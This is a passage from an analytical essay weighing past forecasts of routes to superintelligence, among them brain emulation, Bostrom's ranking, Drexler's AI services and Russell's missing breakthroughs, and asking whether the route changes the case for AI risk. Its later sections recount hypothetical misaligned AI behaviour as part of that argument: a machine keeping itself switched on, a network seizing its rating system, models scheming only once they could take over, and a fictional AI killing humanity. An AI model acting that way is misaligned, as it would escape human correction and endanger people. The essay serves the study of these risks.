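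These dates are close to those in the 2008 roadmap, so emulation has not obviously fallen behind the schedule that Sandberg and Bostrom thought possible, although fewer than 500 people work on it directly. It is no longer a leading candidate for the route to superintelligence because another route advanced much faster.

### Why a map is not enough

Researchers published a connectome of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the worm faithfully. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how quickly it acts or how it changes with experience. Researchers have to measure many of these properties by recording living neurons. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons or 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, usually for minutes or hours, and are mostly too slow to catch individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues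 expect comprehensive recordings of mammalian brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future, so modellers will have to learn to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry.

A simulation that relies on guesswork can reproduce a surprising amount of a fly's brain activity. In 2024 researchers simulated the fly's connectome, giving every neuron the same properties and scaling the strength of all the connections by a single constant, which they set by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. The Decoder covered the company's claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

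Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes events in the virtual world to sensory neurons, updates the brain model and reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body. Those neurons steer walking software that was separately trained to imitate flies. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. What the fly sees has little effect on what it does, and learning and hormones are largely missing.

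Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model like this reproduces the brain accurately. John Tuthill and three colleagues demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* (2026) by connecting a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They trained a neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the body walked very realistically. The worm's wiring contains no information about how to walk on six legs, so the trained network must have supplied it. Mineault made a similar criticism of the fly brains that people set up to play video games online in September 2026. The one that played Beat Saber had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of its visual input.

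The largest attempt to simulate a human brain relied on even more guesswork. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of natural speed. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses it should have had.

These results are consistent with the idea that people could copy a brain without a theory of thought. Most of what the modellers lack is detailed knowledge about cells and synapses, which Sandberg and Bostrom always said they would need. But Hanson's comparison with running an old program without understanding it now looks too optimistic, because a scan of the brain's wiring leaves out many of the numerical values that an old program would already contain.

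### Whether AI could fill the gap

A memo from 2026, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that human emulation would take at least about a year if artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow, because much of the work is physical. To learn how neurons change over hours and days, researchers might have to grow them for the one to three months they need to mature, stimulate them, and then destroy them to read their state. The method would then have to work on at least one mouse before a human brain, since scanning destroys the brain and researchers couldn't go back to record a molecule they had missed. Finally, technicians would cut a human brain into about 1.2 million blocks, swell and stain each one, and image them all. Doing that within a year would take around 16,000 microscopes.

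These are rough calculations, and Claude wrote most of the appendices behind them. But Schons, who led the 2025 report, also doubts that AI can speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up the computing, because chemistry limits the speed of many steps and they have to happen in order. Both writers could be underestimating what a superintelligence would think of. Even so, the claim that emulation will come after AGI, but sooner than it would have without it, requires no exotic assumptions. It is the best supported of the three claims, and it implies that Hanson had the order wrong.

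The memo's central estimate is that an early em would need 20,000 high-end GPUs and cost about $40,000 an hour to run. Memory is the tightest limit because the state of every synapse has to be available all the time. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing speed to be the harder problem. An em might think up to five times as fast as a person, but ten times is unlikely because the GPUs have to synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. Hanson's ems are cheap and very fast, so his scenario would need far better hardware or a way to simplify the model.

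### Emulation as the safer route

The safety argument addresses the second premise of the core case, about unintended goals. A faithful em would inherit a person's motives, so its makers could build a machine with some human values without specifying or even understanding them. People have suggested running many copies of trusted researchers during a dangerous period, gradually enhancing an em until it is superintelligent, or studying an em as a working example of human values.

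According to the memo, none of these uses of brain emulation would help much in the first years of advanced AI. Emulated copies of a trusted researcher would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring a skilled professional. Enhancing an emulation makes sense only if everyone else refrains from building better AI in the meantime. Someone who wants to learn about human values can already question living people, or a language model trained on an enormous amount of writing about those values.

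Even with cheaper computers, a small error in the rules by which synapses change could alter an em's personality. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, and a variant in a single gene measurably affects how people think. The author suggests that the first uploaded person might in effect be drunk or insane. Such an em would still have started from a human brain, but its makers could not rely on it to have the values of the person they chose. Making it much smarter would change it far more than any drug could.

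Having human minds in charge might not produce a good outcome anyway. In *What if Cheap Emulations?*, a talk at a Foresight Institute workshop on emulation, Hanson (2023) described ems who never feel hunger, pain or disease and have beautiful virtual bodies, but work long hours for subsistence wages. Most are copies of the most productive humans. Competition produces this world even though everyone in it has human values. Hanson judges it more favourably than many of his readers do, but anyone who supports emulation on safety grounds has to ask whose values would survive that selection.

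An older objection is that before emulation succeeds, engineers might use a partial understanding of the brain to build an AI that works in some of the same ways but doesn't inherit any person's values. Bostrom raised this worry in his 2014 book, though in 2008 he and Sandberg had listed brain-inspired engineering, including for AI, among the benefits of partial results.

This objection has lost some of its force, because developers built powerful AI without waiting for emulation research. By the memo's estimate, spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, though that figure is an average and allows for a small chance of a large effect. Emulation most lacks an account of how synapses change as a brain learns, and Byrnes thinks AI developers still have to discover the brain's learning algorithm. If he is right, the research needed to make emulations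 faithful is also the most likely to produce the AI he fears.

The strongest case for funding emulation assumes that governments halt the development of more advanced AI, which would give ems time to be useful. The memo gives a 1% chance that the world keeps to such a halt and that ems turn out to matter for safety, and concludes that $100 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about three in a million. The result is proportional to that 1%, which is a guess, so a guess of 10% would make the estimated benefit ten times larger. The calculation also assumes that AGI already exists and can build ems in about a year. If the halt came before AGI, as MIRI wants, researchers would have to develop emulation over decades with weaker tools, and early funding would matter much more.

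Schons originally took up emulation mainly to reduce the risks from AI. He hoped that AI systems whose thought and behaviour came directly from human brains would share more of our values. He now says he is less certain of this, given how fast AI is developing, and puts more weight on the benefits for medicine and neuroscience. Without a long halt to AI development, it is hard to see how emulation could arrive in time to serve as a safety strategy, though it may still be good science.

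### Language models as a loose kind of em

In *Welcome to the decade of Em*, posted on LessWrong in April 2023, Ozyrus (2023) applied Hanson's word "em" to language models, which people had begun to use as simple agents. Ozyrus suggested that a company might replace its marketing department with a fleet of these "Ems" and keep one human expert to check their work, then replace the expert too after noticing that the expert approved everything. Ozyrus thought Hanson had been waiting for better brain scanners and had not foreseen the transformer.

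Specialists in emulation reject the label. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions but, if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, would probably make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer would have the memory or know that it didn't. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A commercial model is even further from being an emulation, because it learns from millions of writers and doesn't copy any one of them.

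Still, an employer who wants a report written does not care what internal processes produce it. Several of Hanson's conclusions require workers who are cheap to copy, but not workers with human minds. Suppose a copy costs $2 an hour to run and does work worth $50 an hour to a customer. Its owner can profit by running another, and so can any competitor with an equally good worker, until the price falls to nearly $2. People who do the same work must then accept about that price or find other work. This result also depends on competition and enough hardware, because a company with the only good model could charge more, and a shortage of chips would raise the running cost.

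Hanson's argument for fast growth also carries over. If an economy gets more machines but has the same number of workers, each new machine adds less output than the one before. Copyable workers remove that limit, so an economy that could copy all its equipment and workers in two months could double every two months, unless Jones's weak links slowed it down.

Language models fit these arguments better than early ems would. By the memo's estimate, the 20,000 GPUs needed for one em could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model. A model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an em would take several hours at $40,000 an hour.

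Hanson expected most ems to be copies of a small number of exceptional people. This also has a rough parallel, since a few leading models do a large share of the work that people give to AI. But his ems earn wages, which they spend on housing and entertainment, and in his talk he suggested that their world would have better art and stories. A language model earns no wages, so the income goes to whoever owns the model and the hardware. Hanson's reasoning about the price of work can therefore be right for language models even though his account of who lives on that income is wrong.

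The social half of *The Age of Em* depends on copying particular people. Hanson expected all the copies of one person to form a clan, whose members would trust one another and share a reputation. He inferred this from how people treat their relatives and how much they would have in common with their own copies. Copies of a language model also have a lot in common, and will tend to make the same mistakes. But we can't infer from human families whether they would favour one another, so that has to be tested in experiments on models.

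Of the arguments for emulation, the safety argument applies least to models trained on human writing. Someone who knew the original person can predict how a faithful emulation will act in a situation the person never wrote about, because the same mechanisms will produce the decision. A model trained on that person's writing may express all their values convincingly but still behave quite differently when the writing gives it nothing to imitate.

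## Bostrom, Drexler and Russell on forecasts that named several routes

Hanson and the young Yudkowsky each expected one route above all. Bostrom, Drexler and Russell were more cautious, so it is harder to judge whether they were right. Bostrom ranked several routes, Drexler forecast how people would organise AI rather than how they would build it, and Russell listed the discoveries he thought were still missing.

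### How Bostrom ranked the routes

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware, and considered how to create the software using bottom-up methods like the brain's. By 2014 he listed more routes, and he told readers of The Conversation that he had no strong opinion about the date.

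In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) ranked the routes in words, without numerical probabilities. He thought true superintelligence might plausibly come first through AI, and gave brain emulation "some chance" of being quickest. He considered genetic selection clearly feasible but slow, and expected the remaining routes to contribute mostly by helping people solve problems, including how to build AI.

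Bostrom thought AI would probably beat brain emulation to superintelligence even if emulation research went well, because a partial understanding of the brain might be enough for somebody to build a brain-inspired, or "neuromorphic", AI first. That possibility also made him wary of emulation research. AI is now far ahead, as he expected, but his explanation has held up much less well. Companies built today's language models without partial emulations, and emulation researchers are still struggling to emulate worms and flies.

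Bostrom felt able to rule out brain emulation for about the next fifteen years, until roughly 2029. Emulation needed several technologies that nobody had yet developed, and his forecast looks likely to hold. He could not rule out AI over the same period, because someone could in principle write a seed AI on an ordinary personal computer, though he thought it unlikely that anyone would soon work out how.

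Bostrom's argument that having several routes makes superintelligence more likely to arrive rests on simple probability. If three routes each have an independent 30% chance of succeeding by some date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But if a single obstacle would block all three, that chance could be as low as 30%. The real routes fall between these cases, since a world war would delay all of them, while a gap in neuroscience might stop emulation and leave AI unaffected. Bostrom was right that having more routes should raise our confidence, but his argument doesn't help predict which one will succeed first.

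### Where trained networks fit in his list

Bostrom described neural networks accurately and with some approval, writing that they could learn from examples and find patterns that nobody had specified. He gave the example of a network trained on sonar signals that could distinguish submarines, mines and sea life better than human experts. But he wrote that he did not mean to rank neural networks above the many other machine learning techniques. He thought of AI as a search for shortcuts to an ideal reasoner, which would make perfect use of all its evidence but need far more computation than any physical computer could perform. He saw neural networks as one family of shortcuts, alongside decision trees, support vector machines and others, each with strengths and weaknesses that people could study mathematically.

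Bostrom was much firmer about learning in general. He wrote that it now seemed clear that a generally intelligent system would need a capacity to learn at the core of its design, not as a later addition. He quoted Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a program that resembled a child's mind and then educate it. Bostrom distinguished this "child machine", which keeps roughly the same architecture and accumulates knowledge, from a seed AI, which redesigns its own architecture. A large trained network is much more like the child machine, so Bostrom had described the basic idea of the present route. But he soon moved on to the seed AI and the intelligence explosion it might cause, to which he devoted a chapter.

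In another passage, Bostrom came even closer, suggesting that a hybrid of brain-inspired and purely artificial techniques might reach human-level intelligence before anyone had worked out all the brain's principles, and that the result might not look much like a brain. This is a fair description of a transformer that a company has trained to predict text and then improved by trial and error. He also wrote that it was not yet clear whether machine intelligence would be like flight, which people achieved by artificial means, or like fire, which they first mastered by copying nature.

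Rerunning the evolution of intelligence by brute force seemed a long way off. Bostrom estimated that doing it within a year would take a computer performing between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Even the lowest figure comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ operations over the year, more than ten trillion times the estimate for training GPT-4. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4 was not as capable as a person at everything. Bostrom also allowed that engineers could greatly reduce the computation by avoiding evolution's waste, such as repeating mutations that have always proved lethal. He could not tell whether the reduction would be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. His list of possible savings did not include starting from human writing, which lets developers skip the evolution of language and the thousands of years people spent accumulating knowledge.

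This makes it hard to say which item on Bostrom's list came true. Today's models use artificial neurons and reinforcement learning, which researchers borrowed from the study of brains and behaviour, so they are partly neuromorphic. They also use a lot of engineering that is not based on biology, and they need so much computation that someone could reasonably call the method brute force. Bostrom's categories overlap, and he never said how he would classify a system that belonged to several.

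Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) points out that Bostrom's book could not have covered the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, which researchers first described three years after the book came out. That excuses Bostrom for missing the transformer, but neural networks in general were already doing well. One had won a leading image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. His remarks on Go suggest that he underestimated them. Go programs had been improving by about one amateur rank a year, and he wrote that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo, which used neural networks, beat Lee Sedol less than two years after the book came out.

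### What Bostrom has said since

Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* is about what people would do with their lives in a "solved world", where AI has gone well. In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, Levy asked him what had changed since the earlier book. Bostrom called himself a "fretful optimist" and said his excitement was consistent with a real possibility of things going wrong. His answer did not mention language models or any other technical development.

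Bostrom's change of emphasis is clearer in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and argues that people alive today might rationally accept a considerable risk of catastrophe for a chance at much longer lives. He had already made the basic argument in 2014, alongside his warnings. He wrote then that anyone who cared only about people who already exist had reason to want faster progress, since nearly all of them would otherwise be dead within a century. But he also argued that faster progress in hardware was probably bad from an impersonal point of view, which counts future generations too.

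Neither argument depends on how people build the AI. Bostrom may well have become more hopeful because language models turned out differently than he had imagined, but his changed tone is not evidence of that or an admission that he had the route wrong.

### Drexler's many services

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), his main work on AI, partly in reply to Bostrom. He objected that studies of superintelligence had usually imagined a single mind pursuing a goal, a picture that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He looked instead at how people produce and use AI systems. Developers produce them through research, and customers use them as services for particular jobs, such as translating a document. He expected these services to multiply until together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services. He called this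 Comprehensive AI Services. In his model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection, which includes agents that each have a limited task.

Drexler's model also allows for very rapid self-improvement, but without a seed AI. One system might generate training data, another propose designs and a third test them. The developers would then use the improved systems to do the same work faster. AI would be improving AI without any program rewriting itself or having the goal of becoming more intelligent.

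The report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler (2023) compared it section by section with what had happened. Few of the early writers have reviewed their own work so systematically. He concluded that his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", even though the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

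Drexler's clearest mistake was about specialisation. He had pictured separate systems for separate services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued against general agents by saying that people who expected them needed to explain how anyone could pack so many different abilities into one system. Language models showed how, and he conceded that this undercut his argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He added that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though he still saw no good reason to.

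Other parts of the report proved more accurate. Drexler had insisted that learning and acting are separable, and language models acquired a great deal of knowledge from text without pursuing goals in the world. He had also said that AI would speed up AI development without self-modifying agents, and by 2023 developers were using language models to produce training data for other models and to give feedback on those models' answers.

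Drexler also came to think that a language model, though it has no goals of its own, can play the part of an AI that does, an unexpected update he called "far from reassuring". Depending on the prompt, it might pursue a modest task or propose a plan for world conquest. He had argued that even a superintelligent system need not seek power, because people could give it tasks with limits on time and resources. But a system that learned to imitate many kinds of people might act out the worst case anyway, whether or not this served any rational purpose.

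The agents of 2026 fit poorly with Drexler's model. Companies compete to offer one general model that can plan a long task, carry it out and check the result, which is close to the product he said had no compelling value. Such an agent is useful because it can work out how to divide a job, whereas a customer using twenty specialised services has to know how to do that. Someone who just wants to make money would also rather tell an agent to earn it than choose which services to buy.

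However, most of these agents receive a task, finish it and stop. They do not usually change their own weights as they work, and a company can use one copy to write a program and another to check it for mistakes. So Drexler was wrong to expect specialised abilities but largely right, so far, to expect limited assignments. This is less comforting than his original picture, because a general agent that is translating a document may have the skills to take over a company's finances, which a translation program lacks. Only the agent's instructions, training and access keep it to the translation.

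Drexler can reply that he never ruled out dangerous agents. He writes in his retrospective that the services model anticipates a world where they could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". But if his model allows for both services and general agents, the appearance of either can't show that it was wrong. The model is easier to test where he was specific, as he was about specialisation. In 2023 he made some new specific forecasts. He expected the best general-purpose systems to combine several models even for language tasks, and the most versatile ones to interpret what people want and coordinate other models. He also expected people who misused AI, through carelessness, ambition or malice, to remain a greater threat than the AI's own goals.

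### Russell's missing breakthroughs

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell named obstacles to superintelligence rather than routes to it. He argued that faster computers would not be enough, because running the wrong algorithm faster only gives the wrong answer sooner. He thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still to come. Machines would need to understand language, have common sense, and build new concepts and theories on old ones. They would also need to discover for themselves the high-level actions that make long-range planning possible, and to manage their own thinking by choosing what was worth working out.

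Russell declined to say when superintelligence would arrive, because he thought nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. His favourite example came from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", and by the next day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell did guess that superintelligence would take longer than most AI researchers expected.

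Developers made very rapid progress on the first item on his list. GPT-3 appeared less than a year after the book, and by 2023 language models could discuss almost any subject and answer many questions that had once seemed to need common sense. OpenAI had taken an architecture that existed when Russell was writing and trained it on much more text with much more computing power, without discovering a new theory of language. Progress on the other items is harder to judge. Today's agents can plan long tasks, and by Alpöge's account Claude made a crucial suggestion in their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which looks like building new ideas on old ones. Developers achieved this partly by training models to reason at length before answering. Russell had not said how new an idea must be to count as a breakthrough, so he could call that training method one while a critic could call it more of the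 same.

Russell considered language models dangerous but did not accept that they were nearly enough for general AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He has described language models as one piece of the puzzle of general AI, and has warned that a system trained to imitate people may pick up human-like goals that nobody can detect. In March 2025 he told New Scientist that the benefits of conventional scaling had plateaued about a year earlier.

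Anyone who took this last remark to mean that progress was about to slow would have been badly surprised by the next twenty months, which ended with the Riemann proof. But conventional scaling meant larger models and more text, and much of the later improvement came instead from trial-and-error training and longer chains of reasoning. That fits Russell's view that scale alone would not be enough. It fits less well with the importance he gave to conceptual breakthroughs, because developers got large gains quickly by adding these methods to the same kind of network.

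Russell's main safety proposal does not depend on who is right about scaling. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people want and to learn it from how people behave, so that they have a reason to accept correction. Someone could think that large networks will soon reach superintelligence and still agree with him that building something else would be better.

### What a hedged list is worth

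Listing several possible routes to superintelligence does not amount to predicting the one that succeeds. Two writers could publish the same list of five routes even if one privately gave a single route a 96% chance and the others 1% each, while the other thought all five equally likely. A long enough list is also almost certain to include the route that succeeds.

Bostrom improved on a plain list of routes by ranking AI ahead of emulation. Hanson rejected that ranking, but it has turned out to be right so far. Bostrom did not rank the routes within AI, which included child machines, seed AI, brain-inspired hybrids and simulated evolution, and the differences among these are what matter in the dispute over Yudkowsky's old posts. Somebody who gave large trained networks a 10% chance and somebody who gave them 70% could both have written Bostrom's chapter, so it is not evidence that he either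 foresaw the present route or dismissed it.

He also wrote in his preface that many of the book's points were "probably wrong". He was right to admit this, but he did not say which points he doubted most, so he deserves little credit for the admission when a particular point fails.

Hedging had a practical benefit. In 2014, a reader convinced that emulation would come first might have spent ten years preparing for it. One who took Bostrom's ranking seriously would have been more likely to work on how to control an AI built by an unknown method, and would have wasted less effort. But that reader had no particular reason to study trained networks, which with hindsight would have been the most useful thing to do. Drexler's readers were in a similar position, because he told them to focus on what AI systems do, not on how developers implement them.

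### Conversation before strategy

Even a writer who names the right route can be wrong about what it will be like, and most of the practical surprises since 2020 have been of this kind. Bostrom expected AIs to be "extremely alien", with strengths and weaknesses very different from ours. His prediction of uneven abilities has held up well, since language models have excelled at some hard tasks while failing at others that people find easy. But he wrote that there was no reason to expect a typical AI to be motivated by love, hate or pride, because programmers would have to make a deliberate and expensive effort to recreate such complex feelings. Language models learned to express all of these by imitating human writing, without anyone programming them one by one, and Bostrom did not describe an alien mind that would seem so familiar to talk to. His claim about motives may still be true, because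 a model can write lovingly without necessarily having any motive that resembles love.

The order in which abilities arrived was also unexpected. Bostrom reported the common view that understanding language as well as an adult does is "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI in general. He wrote that anyone who achieved it would in all likelihood either have an AI that could do everything else people can do or be a very short step from one. But models became fluent in conversation years before they could work reliably on long projects. Bostrom could answer that the early chatbots did not understand language as well as adults do, or that a few years is a short step in the history of a field that began in 1956. Both answers are reasonable, but a reader of the book is unlikely to have expected hundreds of millions of people to be chatting with AI systems that still could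 not be trusted to manage a small business.

Bostrom's expectations about how AI would behave during development drew more on the seed AI than on the child machine. He warned that attempts to build general AI might fail almost completely until someone supplied the last missing component, after which the system could improve itself very rapidly. A child machine that learns from examples would be more likely to show partial abilities first, as language models have done since GPT-3. Researchers have therefore had several years to study systems that are impressive but not superintelligent. A sudden jump could still come later, and Bostrom said only that one was possible. But he considered a much wider range of ways to build the machine than of ways it might behave during development.

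## The claim that the route does not matter to the case for risk

Yudkowsky and Bostrom could concede every error about the route and still hold that superintelligence is as dangerous as they said. Their core argument is about what goals such a machine would have and how it would act. Bostrom's two theses of 2012, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, do not depend on how the machine is built. For example, a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand has a reason to stay switched on, whether a programmer wrote its code or a training run set its weights.

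Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly claim that the route does not matter to the case for risk. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that their core arguments do not depend on whether anyone could ever understand intelligence. They say the basic worry can be understood without computer science: "People keep making smarter computers, and are not in control", and a very smart machine that nobody controls would kill us. Elsewhere in the supplement, they explain that they wrote the book to warn about superintelligence, not about LLMs in particular.

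Yudkowsky and Soares limit their thesis to superintelligence that somebody builds with "anything remotely like current techniques" and something like today's understanding of AI, as quoted in Jakub Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). They do not say that every imaginable route is equally dangerous. The most defensible version of the claim that the route does not matter is that until people have a mature science of giving machines goals, every route they might soon take is dangerous enough to justify the same response. To refute that, a critic would have to show that one route is a lot safer than another, not just a little safer.

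### Putting numbers on the routes

The effect of news about the route can be written as a formula:

P(catastrophe) = sum over routes of P(route) × P(catastrophe given that route)

The overall chance of catastrophe from superintelligence can be estimated by multiplying, for each route, the chance that it reaches superintelligence first by the chance of catastrophe if it does, then adding the results. Someone who once thought designed self-improving AI was the most likely route, and now thinks it will almost certainly be trained networks, would change the first of these chances.

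| Route | Old weight | New weight | Risk on this route | Old contribution | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | 0.30 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Designed self-improving AI | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Trained networks | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.44 | 0.41 |

This person was badly wrong about the route, yet the overall risk falls only from 0.44 to 0.41, because probability has moved from both the safest route and the most dangerous one to a route in between. The route still matters to the risk, since designed AI is three times as dangerous as emulation in this example. The person should also respond to the risk very differently now. Designed AI used to account for about two thirds of it, and trained networks now account for more than nine tenths, so research on self-rewriting programs has lost most of its value.

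If all three routes carried the same risk, their weights would not affect the total risk, and neither would news about the route. The result also depends on the risk assigned to trained networks. If that were 0.1, the same news would lower the total from 0.38 to 0.125, and if it were 0.8, the news would raise the total from 0.52 to 0.79.

Extreme confidence in catastrophe leaves little room for the route to matter. If the risk on every route is between 0.95 and 1, no change in the weights can move the total by more than 0.05. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Someone who gave emulation a weight of 0.3 and a risk of 0.2 could reach a total of at most 0.76, even if every other route were certain to end in catastrophe.

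The formula assumes that superintelligence arrives by some route, and the success of trained networks has made that more likely. If the chance that it arrives this century had risen from 50% to 90%, the chance of catastrophe this century would have risen from 0.22 to about 0.37, even though the risk if it arrives would have fallen slightly. The table also holds the risk on each route fixed, but people have learned a lot about trained networks as these have become the more likely route, and may have good reason to change the 0.4 as well as the weights.

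### What carries over from one route to another

The premise that superintelligence is possible does not depend on the route. Yudkowsky and Soares support it by pointing to machines' advantages in speed and memory, and to chess and Go programs that passed the human level and kept improving, according to a summary by Peter Wildeford that Max Harms (2025) reproduces in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. The chess program Deep Blue was hand-coded and AlphaGo learned from games, so machines have overtaken people by both methods. Progress in trained networks has also made the premise much easier to believe. In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of the book, Clara Collier writes that the existence of fairly advanced AI is by far the most compelling reason to think that extraordinarily advanced AI might exist one day.

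The premise about seeking power mostly applies to the other routes too, but only for machines that pursue long-term goals. A seed AI would be designed to pursue them. Trained networks did not start out that way, since predicting the next word doesn't require long-term goals, but companies now train them to complete long tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want, in the mundane sense that a chess program "wants" to win. An em would have the same ambitions as the person it was copied from, and most people want some money and security without wanting to run the world. Ems therefore give less reason to expect a bid for power, though a few ambitious ones could make many copies of themselves.

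### Where the goals come from

The route matters most to the premise that the machine would have unintended goals. Even people who find the core case convincing see an advantage in starting from a human mind. The LessWrong user S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, defends Yudkowsky and Soares at length but says that superintelligent humans would be easier to align because they would keep most human instincts. An em would share that advantage to the extent that it was a faithful copy. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves favour making humans more intelligent, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

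The makers of a designed AI would have to write down its goal, or a procedure for finding one, and Yudkowsky used to stress that they might leave something out. The AI might then care about love, happiness and novelty but not music or freedom, and build a future without those two. In a 2025 remark that Harms quotes, he said the book does not emphasize this danger because current technology is too crude to get that close to the intended goal. He now expects a trained network to learn a goal that roughly matches what its developers want on the training examples, but produces a very different outcome when the network pursues it to an extreme.

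For example, suppose users give high ratings only to answers that help them. During training, a network that learned to help people and one that learned to collect high ratings would behave identically. With much more power, the first might go on helping while the second took over the rating system. This mistake is different from leaving a value out of a written list, and a programmer who left nothing out could still train the second network.

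Developers also guide their models in words, and *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the state of the art as writing a natural-language document about the personality they want an AI to have. The model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, but it is disputed whether this gives it anything like human values. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that predicting many people takes different machinery from being one person. If so, a language model lacks the main safety advantage of an em (an emulated human brain).

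Unintended goals are therefore a danger on every route, but the argument for expecting them differs by route, and a new argument may be stronger or weaker than the one it replaces. For example, evidence that programmers cannot list everything people value does little to settle whether training can produce a helpful network.

### What the makers can see and practise on

An AI's opacity makes it harder to get its goals right and to correct them later. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* that anyone can inspect a piece of Deep Blue's code and see how it relates to the rest. But in a large language model, the machinery behind one behaviour might be scattered over a thousand places. They accept that scientists could still find ChatGPT hard to understand after decades of study.

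A brain emulation would be at least as hard to interpret as a trained network, because its makers would have copied a brain without understanding it. But people who knew the original person could use that knowledge to predict what the emulation would do. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of brains can. She could also predict a faithful copy of you, though less well after someone had made the copy a thousand times smarter.

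The last premise, that people could not correct a superintelligence afterwards, depends on how much they can learn beforehand. Trained networks have given researchers years of weaker models to study, which a seed AI might not have provided. Barnett and colleagues argue that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed those problems in later versions. They also expect AIs to spend a long time in the position of a company like Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot take over the world.

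Yudkowsky and Soares reply that there is still a "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone and developers can learn from its failures, and an "after", when a failure is fatal. In the supplement they compare relying on earlier alignment methods to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Harms compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid that people detect too late for a second attempt, however much they may have learned from earlier spacecraft. He adds that an AI too weak to take over might not scheme because scheming would not help it, so tests on weaker models could miss the behaviour that matters most.

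Kraus doubts the break between the two periods would be so clean. He thinks incremental safety work could stay useful if abilities do not jump at some threshold. But Harms's point holds even if progress is gradual, because some system will still be the first that could take over. The route affects how well experience with earlier systems prepares people for that one. Each generation of language models has been much like the last, but a seed AI that had rewritten itself a thousand times might have little in common with the program its makers tested.

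Three chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that kills most of humanity. Kraus notes that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis at the start, yet its developers do no real safety testing. He found such carelessness implausible in a world with AI that good. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer. This does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who offered the story as an illustration, but it does show that AI guided by a mathematician can come close to one of Sable's most impressive abilities while people can still study the AI.

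### Collier's objection and Harms's reply

Collier published her review in the magazine Asterisk in September 2025. She says she seriously worries about superintelligence, but she criticizes the quality of the argument. She writes that modern AI has a completely different architecture from the systems Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, as well as different training methods and requirements for progress, "yet nothing about the core MIRI story has changed."

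Her main example is the second chapter, which explains that developers grow AIs through training rather than crafting them by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares use this as evidence that AIs will have strange goals that nobody can control. But Collier says Yudkowsky had already reached this conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AIs. In her account, he argued that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically while it improved itself to superintelligence. If that argument is sound, how people build the earlier, weaker system hardly matters, and she asks why the book spends so much time on it.

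She also thinks the way developers grow AIs, from human writing, might count against the conclusion. Chatbots' misbehaviour has so far seemed quite comprehensible to her. For instance, flattering users keeps them engaged, which makes money. She calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", because Yudkowsky and Soares cite present systems when these look alarming and fall back on pure theory when they do not. The objections answered in the book's chapter on why AI would kill us, such as that humans might be useful trading partners, were all available in 2008.

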